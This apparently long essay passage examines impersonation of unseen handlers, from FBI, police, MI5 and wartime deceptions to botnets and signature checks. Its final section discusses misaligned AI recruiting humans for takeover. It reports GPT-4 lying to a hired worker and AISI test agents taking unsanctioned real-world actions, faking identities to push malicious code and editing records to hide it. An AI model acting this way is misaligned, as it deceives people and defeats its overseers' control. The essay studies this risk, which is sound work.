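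In a letter with his next delivery, on 31 July, he explained why these payments should not have reassured him. American security forces had limited budgets, he wrote, and $10,000 or $20,000 was normal bait for them. They might offer $100,000 or more, but they would not deliver it. He asked the buyer not to be offended, but said the payments so far were exactly what an adversary would be likely to send. The letter also offered the rest of his documents for a total of $5 million, mostly in packages at $100,000 each.

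On 28 August the FBI paid $70,000 for one package. This brought the total to the $100,000 he had first asked for, but in three instalments over 11 weeks. He had thought the Americans would never pay that much at once, so by his own reasoning he still had no good evidence of who was paying him. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and Wife Sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses* records that he made another delivery on 9 October, and that the FBI then arrested him and his wife Diana.

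Police can also afford to pay more than Toebbe assumed because, unlike a real buyer, they may get the money back. The government recovered $54,300 of the $100,000, according to Snyder. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of West Virginia's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and his wife sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses* gives Toebbe's fine as $45,700, which equals the remainder.

An early payment may even be a bad sign. A cautious intelligence service might not want to pay a stranger before examining his goods, whereas police who want to keep a suspect talking have good reason to pay early. Suppose a real service would pay in advance half the time and the police 90% of the time. An operative who was 90% confident that his handler was real should be only about 83% confident after the money arrives. These figures are invented, but an operative should become less confident whenever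 a handler passes a test that impostors pass more often than real handlers do.

### Second channels and sign-offs

An operative who checks an order through a second channel can learn whether whoever controls that channel agrees with it. This helps only if the impostor doesn't control the second channel too, so the operative needs to have it before the impostor appears or find it himself. The FBI left Toebbe letters at the dead drops with new instructions for communicating, including overlapping ProtonMail accounts and a system of short codes. Toebbe was grateful for what he called "a more secure method to write", but all the channels he now had went to the FBI.

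He could have approached the Brazilian embassy himself, at some risk of being seen, but officials who were willing to put up a signal for the FBI would presumably have vouched for "Bob" too. In other cases, checking through a second channel would have exposed the impersonator. For example, another call to the Soviet embassy would have exposed Droujinsky.

Toebbe also devised a duress signal. In a note on his June memory card, he pointed out that he had ended all his emails with "Yours truly". If he ever had to write from the old account again, he would end with "Sincerely" to show that he had written the message himself and wasn't being forced to. A captor who imitated his earlier emails would have used the wrong ending.

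But a duress signal is useful only if the captor does not know about it, and Toebbe had described his to the FBI. Even if the buyer had been genuine, the signal could only have warned him that someone had caught Toebbe. An operative who fears a takeover needs the handler to include a small sign in his messages that would be missing if someone else started writing from his account. Toebbe never asked for one. Even that would fail if the impersonator found the arrangement in old messages or made the handler reveal it, or if the operative did not notice that the sign was missing.

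### How a digital signature works

A digital signature is a mathematical proof that a message came from the holder of a particular private key. The signer keeps this key and gives a matching public key to anyone who may need to check his messages. His software reduces the message to a hash, a number that changes unpredictably if anyone alters even a comma, and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient's software uses the public key to turn the signature back into a hash, and compares this with a hash it computes from the message that arrived.

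In RSA, a widely used method, both steps consist of raising a number to a power and keeping the remainder after a division. In a toy example, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of the message is 4. The signer works out 4⁷, which is 16,384, and divides it by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The recipient works out 16³, which is 4,096, and divides that by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. A forger who guessed 17 as the signature would get 29 instead, and the recipient would reject the message.

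Anyone can work out the private key in this example by noticing that 33 is 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are far harder to factor. Any handler with a computer, whether a person or an AI, can sign every message this way with almost no effort.

A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly this message. It doesn't prove who that person was, whether they had stolen the key, or whether they were acting under police direction. It also doesn't prove when they signed, so an impostor could resend an old order unless it contained a date or a fresh number chosen by the recipient. The recipient must also have got the public key from the right person. If the FBI had signed its messages with the key for Bob Burns, every signature would have been valid.

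### Hansa and AlphaBay

In 2017 the Dutch police took over Hansa, a market for drugs and other illegal goods on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach with software that hides their location. They seized control on 20 June, after two administrators were arrested in Germany (DutchNews.nl, 2017). Petra Haandrikman, who led the Dutch team, told KrebsOnSecurity (2017) that they connected Hansa's database servers in Lithuania to their own in the Netherlands, which gave them a live copy of the database, and then copied the site's code. The site never really went offline. IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018) says the code let the police modify the site and collect more intelligence.

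Users kept their accounts and trading histories, and the moderators kept working for what they thought was the old management. When one of the site's staff started a discussion about fentanyl, a powerful opioid, the police took part in what Haandrikman called "a pretty good dialogue" and Hansa banned the drug. In early July the American authorities shut down AlphaBay, a larger rival, and its customers rushed to Hansa. The police closed registration for a few days to keep track of the orders. Hansa's regular users defended the decision on social media as a way to teach newcomers how to behave. While registration was closed, one user reportedly sold his account for $40.

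Nothing on Hansa could have exposed the police, because nearly everything on the site was genuine. Hansa gave sellers transaction records with the market's digital signature, according to a Slashdot summary of press reports. If the signing key was on the servers the police copied, they could have produced valid signatures too. The operation ended on 20 July (*AlphaBay and Hansa taken down in coordinated operations*, 2017).

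Keys that the sellers kept themselves gave better protection. After closing Hansa, the police tried its users' passwords on another site, Dream Market. By 24 July they controlled up to 16 sellers' accounts there, according to a researcher quoted in Sophos' *Dark web encryption can't save you from yourself* (2017). They replaced the sellers' keys for PGP, a common program for encrypting and signing messages, with their own, and accidentally left the name "Dutch Police" on it, according to Slashdot. Other users noticed. Even without this mistake, a careful customer could have seen that the key had changed, because an account password does not reveal a private key stored on the seller's own computer.

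A changed PGP key was a weaker warning of an impostor that summer than it would normally have been, because the police operation had led genuine sellers to change theirs too. *Dark web bust has drug dealers worried* (NL Times, 2017) reports that TNO, a Dutch research institute, found that a number of genuine sellers had moved to Dream Market and changed their names and keys after Hansa closed. TNO took this as a sign of panic, since sellers do not usually change either without a pressing reason.

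AlphaBay's return tested the opposite case, that of a person returning after an absence with an old key. In August 2021 someone using the name DeSnake, an original moderator of AlphaBay, announced that the market was reopening. Its founder, Alexandre Cazes, had died in custody in Thailand after his arrest in 2017. The person using DeSnake's name offered a PGP key as proof of identity. Ian Gray, an analyst at the security firm Flashpoint, said he had verified the key, according to CyberScoop's *Four years after FBI shut it down*.

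The key was strong evidence that the newcomer had something of DeSnake's. But DarkOwl's *AlphaBay Marketplace Returns* reports that Trappy, an arrested AlphaBay spokesman, had claimed that DeSnake and "alpha02", apparently Cazes's alias, were the same person. If Trappy was right, DeSnake was dead and someone else was using his key. Several people who had been associated with AlphaBay confirmed that the newcomer was DeSnake. This was useful additional evidence because a thief with the key might not have known how to talk to them.

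None of this could rule out that the real DeSnake was now working for the police, since he would still have had the right key, memories and turns of phrase. Flashpoint's *What's Old Is New Again* reports that a forum administrator called Paris believed DeSnake was legitimate but could not prove that law enforcement had not "compromised" him. Paris's assessment seems right. Hansa's users had much less evidence about who was running their market, and most apparently did not ask for more.

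In 2025 ShinyHunters, a name associated with the stolen-data trading forum BreachForums, announced that police had taken over the forum and its official PGP key. CyberInsider's *BreachForums relaunch shuts down amid claims of law enforcement takeover* describes the announcement, which ShinyHunters signed with a different key. heise online's *Ex-admin of darknet marketplace warns* notes that ShinyHunters had used this second key for years, and argues that the police were unlikely to control it because they would hardly want to warn criminals about their own investigation.

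Asking whether an impostor would want to send a particular message is sensible, but the answer is less obvious here than heise online suggests. Haandrikman had said that one aim of the Hansa operation was to break users' trust in dark markets, and a false warning might do that with little effort. The official key soon stopped being useful, because anyone who downloaded a January 2026 leak of the forum's data could sign as the forum. The leak included the private key for signing official messages, according to ThaiCERT's *BreachForums Database Leak Exposes Over 324,000 User Accounts* (2026).

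### Torpig and Conficker

Computers can also take orders from someone they cannot see. A botnet is a network of infected computers, or bots, that criminals control remotely. In 2009 researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took over a botnet called Torpig, which stole passwords and bank details. *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, by Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, describes how easy it was to pose as Torpig's controllers.

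Torpig's bots found their controllers by using the date to calculate a list of internet addresses. Each bot tried the addresses in order and accepted the first server that replied in the right form. All the bots calculated the same list, so anyone who knew the method could work out next week's addresses, and the criminals had not registered them in advance. The researchers bought addresses for three weeks starting on 25 January, when a .com or .net address cost about $5 to $10 a year, and set up a server that gave the expected reply. They saw about 182,800 infected computers in ten days.

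The required reply was a shared secret, which the researchers had learned by studying the program. They sent only an acknowledgement and never new settings, because they worried about what a change might do to an infected computer in, say, a hospital. But they had to keep answering, because otherwise the bots would have switched to a backup address that the criminals owned.

The criminals got the botnet back through a second channel. Mebroot, the program that had installed Torpig on the computers, contacted its own server every two hours using encryption that no public tool could break. On 4 February the criminals used Mebroot to distribute a new version of Torpig that calculated addresses differently. The bots then stopped contacting the researchers, who had paid for 11 more days.

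Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers from late 2008, also calculated a daily list of addresses, 250 of them in its first version. Many outside groups worked out the list and registered some of the addresses, which let them count the infected computers but not give them orders. *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) explains that Conficker's creators had built a public key into the worm to verify files. When an infected computer downloaded a file from one of the addresses, the worm checked the file's signature with RSA, decrypted the file and checked its hash. It discarded the file if anything failed to match.

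The Conficker worm carried the public key inside it, so an impostor had no first contact to intercept. Its creators could do this because they created both ends of the relationship. Toebbe tried something similar by mailing out a ready-made identity for his buyer, but he included the private key.

*Conficker's 6m strong botnet confounds security probes* (The Register, August 2010) reported that nobody had broken Conficker's cryptographic defences. It added that the owners might have been quietly selling parts of the botnet, and that investigators had no way of knowing. The infected computers might not have detected a sale either. If the owners had handed over the private key, the computers would have accepted the buyer's files as readily as the owners'.

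### Why people stop checking

Conficker could check every file because checking took a moment and a failure had no awkward consequences. Toebbe's best test took seven weeks to arrange and required a trip to Washington. He also seemed embarrassed to ask for the signal, and apologised for being "so stubborn and untrusting". The agent told him there was no need to apologise and that a careful man was much better than a reckless one. Youssef, the FBI agent who posed as a jihadist, had praised Mohamed Mohamud's caution in the same way. Such praise is easy for an impersonator to give, and it may make the operative feel that he has already been careful enough.

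After the signal, Toebbe never again asked the buyer to prove who he was. He kept noticing problems, including the suspicious size of the payments. In August he was "very alarmed" by the location of a dead drop, which did not seem to follow the rules the buyer had taught him, but he wrote that he would trust the buyer's experience. By then he had handed over secrets twice and was about to do so again. If the buyer was the FBI, Toebbe was going to prison. This may have made the possibility harder for him to consider, though his messages cannot prove it.

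The sellers on Dream Market had more practice than Toebbe but still neglected simple precautions. Sophos found that those who lost their accounts had reused their passwords and had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Such precautions are a small daily nuisance and very rarely make a difference. If one message in 1,000 comes from an impostor, someone who checks every message will usually find nothing wrong for months, and may well give up before the impostor's message arrives.

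A machine that repeats a fixed check won't skip it out of boredom or embarrassment, as a person might, but it can't detect a danger the check doesn't cover. Conficker, for example, would have run any file with a valid signature, whoever held the key. Paris saw that DeSnake's key was valid but still wondered whether the police had got to him.

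## What an impersonator can do with the operatives

Once an operative believes that an impersonator is the handler, the impersonator can collect evidence for an arrest, find out who else is involved, keep the operative busy with harmless work or mislead him with false orders. These aims often conflict. An arrest usually stops the flow of information, and an operative who follows a false order may soon discover that it was false.

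### Collecting evidence and names

An impersonator who wants evidence needs the operative to believe him only until prosecutors have enough for a trial. That took less than a day with Semenko and several months with Rocha. The impersonator normally chooses when to stop, and he can make promises freely because the arrest comes before anyone expects him to keep them.

Learning about a network takes longer, because people mention their friends gradually. Mohamed Sagha had known the FBI's paid source for about four months before he brought up another supporter, and Squillacote had known her South African emissary for about two months when she told Ziemer about him. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, noted that hacking the accounts of prominent Islamic State members instead of closing them can reveal where the members are. Such a deception has no set end, but it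 often stops when the authority acts on what it has learned, because arresting one member may warn the rest.

### MI5's own fifth column

An impersonator who wants to keep operatives harmless has to maintain the deception for as long as they are dangerous. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, kept up one such deception for at least four years.

Early in the Second World War, MI5 suspected that the British branch of Siemens, a German engineering company, was hiding a fifth column, a group that secretly helps an enemy from inside a country. Victor Rothschild, who ran MI5's counter-sabotage section, sent Eric Roberts, a former bank clerk who had spied on British fascists for years, to investigate under the name Jack King. After a year the two men concluded that there was no spy ring at Siemens and no fifth column, according to the BBC's *Surrey bank clerk turned MI5 Spy*. But they had found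 several people who wanted to join one, so at the beginning of 1942 Rothschild decided to run one himself.

Roberts now claimed to be an officer of the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, looking for people loyal to Germany. This was false-flag recruitment, and his recruits had no real German handler to compare him with. MI5 gave him a forged Gestapo card and a flat with hidden microphones. He did not speak German especially well and had visited Germany only on holiday, according to the BBC's *MI5's star wartime agent worked as bank clerk*, but his recruits were mostly British and seem not to have minded.

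Roberts's most important recruit was Marita Perigoe, a secretary whose husband was detained as a fascist. She wanted to start a sabotage campaign, but Roberts persuaded her that the Gestapo needed information instead, and she turned out to be very good at getting it. MI5's *Eric Roberts' undercover work in World War II* describes how she copied details of military operations from her employer's papers and sketched the security arrangements at factories she visited. She also found other recruits. Hilda Leech, who worked for the Petroleum Board, reported regularly on the country's fuel dumps. Edgar and Sophia Bray reported on an amphibious tank that was being tested in secret. Hans Kohout, whose employer made aluminium foil, described Window, the metal strips that British bombers would later drop to confuse German radar.

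The recruits thought their information was going to Berlin, but it went to MI5, which then tried to stop the leaks at their source. Milmo (2014) reported in *Enemy within* that most of Roberts's contacts at first suspected him of being an MI5 plant, and that he was unusually good at talking them out of it. MI5 paid Perigoe £4 a week and supplied invisible ink. It also arranged meetings in the basement of an antique shop, because the group had "somewhat melodramatic ideas" about secret service work.

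The recruits could not easily ask Berlin about King, and they did not expect to see what became of their reports. Some found their own evidence that he was genuine. Nancy Brown, who had given Roberts details of Brighton's air defences, told him with a grin that she thought her information had helped in a raid that killed a pregnant woman and two children. Her information had not helped, but the raid must have made King more convincing to her.

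By the end of the war Roberts had identified about 500 people with some sympathy for Germany. Epsom & Ewell History Explorer's *Jack King* explains that only a small number of them believed they were working for Germany, and Milmo counted seven in the inner circle. The 500 are often mistaken for his network, but Roberts deceived a few people for years and collected the names of the many others through them. MI5 also planned for sympathisers to get small Union Flag badges if an invasion seemed close, supposedly to identify them to the Germans but really to show the authorities whom to arrest.

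### Why MI5 never prosecuted them

MI5 and the police thought a prosecution would fail because any defence lawyer would accuse Roberts of provoking the crimes. There was also some doubt about whether the recruits had committed espionage, since none of them had dealt with a genuine German agent. A trial would also have exposed Roberts, which is the reason given in the Kirkus review of *Agent Jack*, Robert Hutton's book on the case.

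One officer argued that exposing the group without a trial would humiliate perhaps a hundred fascists but drive the movement underground, where MI5 would find it much harder to investigate. MI5 preferred to continue the operation. In January 1946 Roberts gave Perigoe and Kohout counterfeit German medals and thanked them for their work. MI5 was still planning to pay Perigoe that year, though at only £2 a week. The operation seems to have faded out by 1947, and the recruits apparently never learned the truth. After Kohout died in 1979, his son found the medal among his things. The government released the files in 2014.

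Some people inside MI5 objected that Roberts was encouraging disloyalty. Guy Liddell, its director of counter-espionage, admitted that Roberts was an agent provocateur "in a very mild sense", but thought there was no other way of finding out about disloyal people. Roberts had orders not to encourage hostile acts, and he turned down proposals for sabotage. But he gave people who wanted to betray secrets someone to pass them to, as well as a salary, lessons in secret writing and the hope of a medal. Perigoe might have copied fewer documents if nobody had been collecting them.

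Kohout's case is the best answer to this objection. He said that without Roberts he would have taken his information to the embassy of a neutral country friendly to Germany. He may have exaggerated his determination because he thought Roberts was in the Gestapo, but he did have access to valuable secrets. When the RAF first used Window, over Hamburg in July 1943, it lost 12 aircraft, about 1.5% of the force, when losses had been averaging about 5%. Jack Furner, a wartime navigator, gives these figures in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003). Germany had independently invented the same device, so Kohout could not have taught it the principle, but he could have warned it to prepare. Losses did rise again once the Germans had adapted.

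The case for Roberts is much weaker for recruits who had nothing important to give away. Kirkus Reviews judged that British Nazi sympathisers never posed a major threat and were mostly incompetent, though Hutton thought a number of them could have done serious harm. MI5 claimed that Roberts kept much vital information from Berlin, but that depends on how many recruits would have found another way to send it, which nobody can now establish.

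### Operation Corona

Misleading orders need to be believed only until someone carries them out, which in the air war over Germany could take a few minutes. German night-fighter pilots, though not secret operatives, took orders by radio from controllers they could not see. In Operation Corona, which began on the night of 22 October 1943 during a raid on Kassel, German speakers in England imitated those controllers.

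Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret* describes the procedure. Listeners at RAF Kingsdown in Kent waited for a German controller to come on the air, then passed his frequency to a powerful transmitting station at Rugby, which had less than two minutes to tune to it. Rugby first transmitted just strongly enough for a checking station to confirm the frequency. When Kingsdown was ready, Rugby switched to high power, and the speakers at Kingsdown began talking to the pilots.

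Many of the speakers were Jewish refugees from Germany, who had no foreign accent, according to the Secret WW2 Learning Network's *Operation Corona*. They ordered German pilots to land or sent them away from the bombers. Peggy West's *RAF Bomber Command, “Y” Service (B.26 Group)*, a memoir by one of the RAF's radio listeners, adds that the speakers gave false fog warnings, disrupted the counts that Germans used to tune their radios, and sometimes read poetry or relayed Hitler's speeches. The listeners had followed German pilots and ground stations for years and knew their call signs, code words and small habits.

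The impersonators did not have to convince every pilot. A false fog warning, for example, could work even on a pilot who thought it was probably British. He might run out of fuel with nowhere to land if he ignored a real warning, whereas obeying a false one would only waste a flight. It was therefore safer for him to obey, even though doing so helped the bombers if the warning was false.

In a takeover the real handler normally has to stay silent, but here he was talking at the same time as the impostor. The pilots could hear two men, each telling them to ignore the other. During one argument, West recalls, the German controller lost his temper and swore. The speaker at Kingsdown told the pilots, "The Englander is now swearing," and the German shrieked that he was the one swearing. This was true, but it didn't help the pilots identify the real controller, because an impostor would have said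 the same.

The Germans tried to counter the false orders by using women as controllers. West explains that they had shot down a British bomber carrying a German-speaking crew member and radio jamming equipment, and assumed that the orders came from aircraft like it. They knew that the RAF would not let women fly over Germany, so a woman's voice should have proved that a controller was genuine. SMU's *Operation Corona* gives a simpler explanation, that the Germans hoped a change of voices would help. If West is right, the test made sense for catching an impostor in an aircraft, but it was useless against one in Kent. The British had expected the change and had women ready. In one exchange, the German and British women ended up laughing and had to stop transmitting.

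The number of bombers Corona saved is hard to estimate. The British used it on every raid from 3 November 1943, but Bomber Command lost about 600 aircraft in some 10,000 flights during the Battle of Berlin, from that month until March 1944. That loss rate of 6% was slightly worse than the average before Window. Losses might have been higher without Corona, since Berlin was a hard target and the Germans had improved their tactics. The historian Alfred Price estimated that the whole jamming effort saved 1,000 bombers, but nobody has separated out the contribution of the false controllers. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, declined to give any figure, but he observed that losses fell sharply after each new countermeasure and rose again as the Germans found an answer to it.

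### Plans to imitate Islamic State's commanders

In April 2016 Sanger reported in the New York Times article *ISIS Targeted by Cyberattacks in a New U.S. Line of Combat* that the United States was planning something similar online. According to the article, the military's Cyber Command had begun by placing hidden software, called "implants", in Islamic State's networks to learn how its commanders behaved online. It then planned to imitate the commanders or alter their messages, so that fighters would move to places where American drones or local ground forces could attack them more easily.

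An implant lets an impersonator read the commander's old messages, copy his style and write from his account. If a fighter asked for a detail from last week's conversation, the impersonator might well give the right answer. But the real commander is still there, and he may soon hear that his men have gone somewhere he did not send them. If a false order leads them into an air strike, the survivors have a strong reason to find out who sent it.

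The plan caused an argument inside the American government. The National Security Agency had spent years placing implants in foreign networks to listen. Its officials complained that once the military used an implant for an attack, the militants would abandon that channel and perhaps move to one that was harder to find or decrypt. An authority that sends a false order can therefore lose more than it gains from the deception. Sending one makes most sense when the order matters a great deal, or when the authority expects to lose the channel soon anyway.

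Sanger spoke to more than half a dozen officials, but they were describing a plan, and it is not clear that anyone carried it out. The wider campaign did grow to include a secret task force and an operation called Glowing Symphony, which KCUR (2019) describes as one of the largest and longest cyber attacks in American military history. American officials called the campaign's results a consistent disappointment in Sanger and Schmitt (2017), *U.S. Cyberweapons, Used Against Iran and North Korea, Are a Disappointment*. But Vumetric's *Documents Describe US Cyber Command's Campaign to Hack ISIS* (2020) reports that, according to government documents from 2016, the effort to disrupt the group's media operations eventually succeeded, despite a shortage of data storage and slow approval of targets. Even this favourable verdict is little help in judging the plan to imitate commanders, because disrupting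 propaganda is a different task from sending fighters to the wrong place.

### When operatives doubt genuine orders

Once operatives know that someone is impersonating their handlers, they may also begin to doubt real orders. Sanger's sources wanted this. They said the government had decided to talk about its cyber attacks partly because "a bit of boasting" might make Islamic State trust its communications less and deter some recruits. General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, preferred to say very little. He wanted to surprise the militants, and expected them to have some problems caused by the Americans and some ordinary computer problems. If they could not tell them apart, they might distrust their equipment even without an announcement.

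Distrust can do more damage than the false orders. If a commander sends 100 orders, an enemy forges one more, and the fighters start confirming every order by courier, that one forgery delays 100 genuine orders. Announcing that orders are being forged might have the same effect without any forgery, as long as the fighters believe it.

People who expect deception can also disregard true information. On the night of 17–18 August 1944, British aircraft faked an advance towards Kiel, and German night fighters took off in large numbers to meet it. The next night, real bombers flew over much the same area on their way to Bremen. Furner recalled that the Germans ignored the bombers because they thought this was another feint.

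Spreading distrust among operatives is hard to combine with the other uses of impersonation. MI5 kept its operation secret, so it could go on deceiving Perigoe but could not frighten other Nazi sympathisers by revealing it. The Dutch police managed some deception and some deterrence with Hansa by running the market secretly for a month and then announcing what they had done. The order matters because publicity makes later impersonation harder.

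### How the Freedom of Russia Legion fought back

An impersonated organisation can try to show people which contacts are genuine. On 14 March 2024, the Freedom of Russia Legion warned on X that the FSB had become more active online, and reminded readers that its website listed its only official Telegram channel. The post's text appears in *Russian Intelligence Service-backed Campaigns Impersonate the CIA to Target Ukraine Sympathizers*, a study of the fake sites by the security company Silent Push.

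The notice gave volunteers a simple rule, but they needed the real website to apply it. Russia blocks that site, and a clone can copy the warning along with the rest of the text. Silent Push found that some fakes mixed genuine links with false ones. On one clone of the Legion's site, the button for people who wanted to help without fighting led to the Legion's own form, while the button for joining a combat unit led to a form controlled by the impersonators. A visitor who tested only the first button would have been reassured. Visitors also couldn't identify the fake by its use of Google Forms, because the real Legion used them too.

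Artem Tamoyan, the web developer who noticed the clones, tried to get them taken down rather than teach people to recognise them. He wrote to the companies that had registered or hosted the addresses, told them that each site was posing as another, and suggested they check the real address on Wikipedia. He did not have to prove that the FSB was responsible, because the companies' rules forbid phishing by anyone. Mediazona reported that by October 2024 he had achieved his main aim of getting the fakes out of the top search results. He thought the publicity had made people more careful.

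But the clones kept reappearing. Silent Push, which worked with Tamoyan, found more copies and linked them to sites impersonating the CIA, the Russian Volunteer Corps and the surrender project "I Want to Live". Tamoyan pointed out that an FSB officer can always write to someone directly, which no complaint to a hosting company will prevent.

Warnings like these can also deter the Legion's real volunteers, who learn that anyone answering in its name may be the FSB. Russian trials can have the same effect. In October 2024 a Moscow court sentenced Yevgeny Mishchenko, a 50-year-old activist, to 12 years. He admitted trying to contact the Legion but said they had only exchanged messages. The court did not try to establish who had written to him in the Legion's name, so people who read about the case cannot tell whether he reached the real Legion or a fake. The safest response for a volunteer is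 to write to nobody, which suits the FSB even if nobody fills in another form.

### What impersonation costs

An impersonator who wants to remain credible has to allow some harm. The Dutch police presumably let drugs keep reaching Hansa's buyers for a month. Roberts had to listen politely while people wished for the deaths of their neighbours, and he taught some of them secret writing, which they could have used with a real German agent. Misleading orders may only move the danger. If a false commander sends armed men to a place where drones can hit them more easily, the people who live there are at risk from both the men and the drones.

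Operatives also act without instructions. MI5 found Perigoe difficult to control, and she regularly scolded King for his lack of ambition. She collected much of her material on her own initiative. MI5 was fortunate that she gave it all to Roberts, since he could not have stopped her from offering it to someone else. Ronald Creasy, another member of the group, proposed a target for sabotage. A false handler can refuse such proposals, but if he refuses too often, his operatives may begin to wonder why they need him. They may then look for a more active handler or carry out the attack without one.

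This means that keeping people harmless takes a lot of work, even when the deception costs only a few pounds a week. Someone has to meet them, praise them, remember what he told them and notice when they are losing patience. According to an MI5 file quoted in the BBC's *Eric Roberts*, the value of the information depended largely on the character of the central agent. If Roberts had fallen ill, MI5 would have needed another agent to pose as the Gestapo's man and would have had to explain the change to the committed Nazis Roberts had been deceiving.

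Impersonation also harms the organisation whose name the impersonator uses. This is an advantage if the organisation is an enemy. It would not have hurt Britain if British fascists had learned to distrust the Gestapo. But the Mossad, if Perry's sources were right, put an ally at risk. The fake CIA sites cause trouble for the real agency, which set up a Telegram channel so that people in closed countries could reach it. The impersonators reposted the CIA's instructional video on YouTube with their own addresses in place of the real ones, so a Russian who wants to contact the CIA now has good reason to hesitate.

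The public may suffer most when an impersonator claims to be from its own police or security service. Ukrainians who know that Russian recruiters pose as SSU officers are harder to recruit, but they also have less reason to cooperate when a real officer calls. Someone who hangs up on every supposed investigator to avoid the Russians may also hang up on an officer who is trying to warn him.

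## What it would mean to have an AI as the unseen handler

An AI system could write to thousands of operatives at once and remember what it had told each of them, but it could not meet them in person, the way Eric Roberts met his in the basement of an antique shop. It would need people for physical tasks, which is the main reason some researchers expect a misaligned AI to recruit them.

### Why an AI might need people

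Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) is a detailed early statement of the argument, written partly to answer people who asked how an AI without a body could be dangerous. Karnofsky imagined a huge number of AI systems cooperating against humanity, each able to do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. Because people could find the servers and switch them off, he expected the AIs to use human allies to get property where they could operate safely.

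The AIs might deceive or blackmail their human allies, or sincerely promise to treat them better once AIs were in charge. The allies would rent servers and buildings in their own names. Since the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities might find it very hard to detect what the AIs were doing there.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed human labour among 11 things that could help an AI gain power. An AI might recruit people through payment, promises, persuasion or coercion. It would need fewer recruits if better robots let it control more factories, vehicles and laboratories directly. Carlsmith offered the list partly to show how many obstacles an AI would face, and called the step from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial".

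*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how much even several hundred million desk workers could achieve. New products need physical prototypes, components that may be hard to find, trials, regulatory approval and sales. Much of this takes time and contact with people. These constraints make a quick takeover less likely, but they also make human recruits more useful to an AI that attempts one. An AI that depends on people to maintain its computers and power supply also has a reason not to provoke them, so it might prefer to hire people quietly.

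The law is another obstacle, because an AI cannot sign a lease or own a bank account in its own name. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that an AI also cannot have criminal intent, because the law treats it as software. If it hired people who did not know they were helping with a crime, they might lack criminal intent too. A court could then find it hard to hold anyone responsible, which would suit a handler who wanted to keep operatives ignorant.

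The recruiter behind Privet Bot risked little, but he was presumably a man who could one day be arrested. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that defence planners have prepared for human enemies, whereas an AI outside human control might be impossible to deter or threaten. Defenders might still be able to cut it off from its computers, money or helpers.

### Agents that approached people during tests

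The best-known story of an AI hiring a person is weaker evidence than it sounds. In a test made public in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 encountered a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors, and turned to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have impaired vision. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a human researcher had suggested and arranged much of this, though the model itself chose to lie.

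In July 2026 AI agents went much further without a researcher suggesting it. An AI agent is a model that can pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge for agents on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

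In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent messages and files directly to other people. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

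The invented identities are a simple form of false flag, and nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. But it sought only one person's approval for one change, and it did not then direct anybody. The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately left the internet open and switched off some safety filters, and an error in some runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI was still uncertain when the agent understood that its actions were real and how far it thought it was in a fictional test.

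### Services through which agents hire people

An agent can also get help from strangers openly, by paying them. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post paid jobs for people. More than 776,000 people had signed up by July, according to the company's own figures in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The agents usually work for a company or a developer. Krook quotes an agent's job post for someone to meet "my human David" outside a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi.

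*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 jobs publicly visible on the site on 20 February. At least 99 had come through channels built for software. This does not prove that an AI posted them, because a person can use the same channels to automate their own work. The site labelled the employer as human in 300 of the 303 jobs, including all 99, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether an AI had posted a job.

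Some of the jobs would have been useful to a hidden handler, such as setting up accounts for someone else, standing in for another person and checking physical locations. The median price for all jobs was $25 per worker. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 of the 303 jobs with only one false alarm, so the site could have caught many of them with little effort.

The size of the site's workforce is a poor measure of how much work is done through it. A reporter spent two days looking for jobs there and earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page for a job and submitted a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. On the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, the company describes more substantial work, including an experiment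 with a laundromat managed by AI. Even if all of this works as described, a courier who delivers a parcel for $25 has not agreed to keep a secret or break the law.

### How well an AI can persuade

A handler also has to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people. In one experiment, champion debaters and AI systems discussed British policy questions with participants by text. The debaters had researched the subjects in advance and could win up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, they shifted participants' opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

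In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised about 7p more per person and an AI raised about 21p more.

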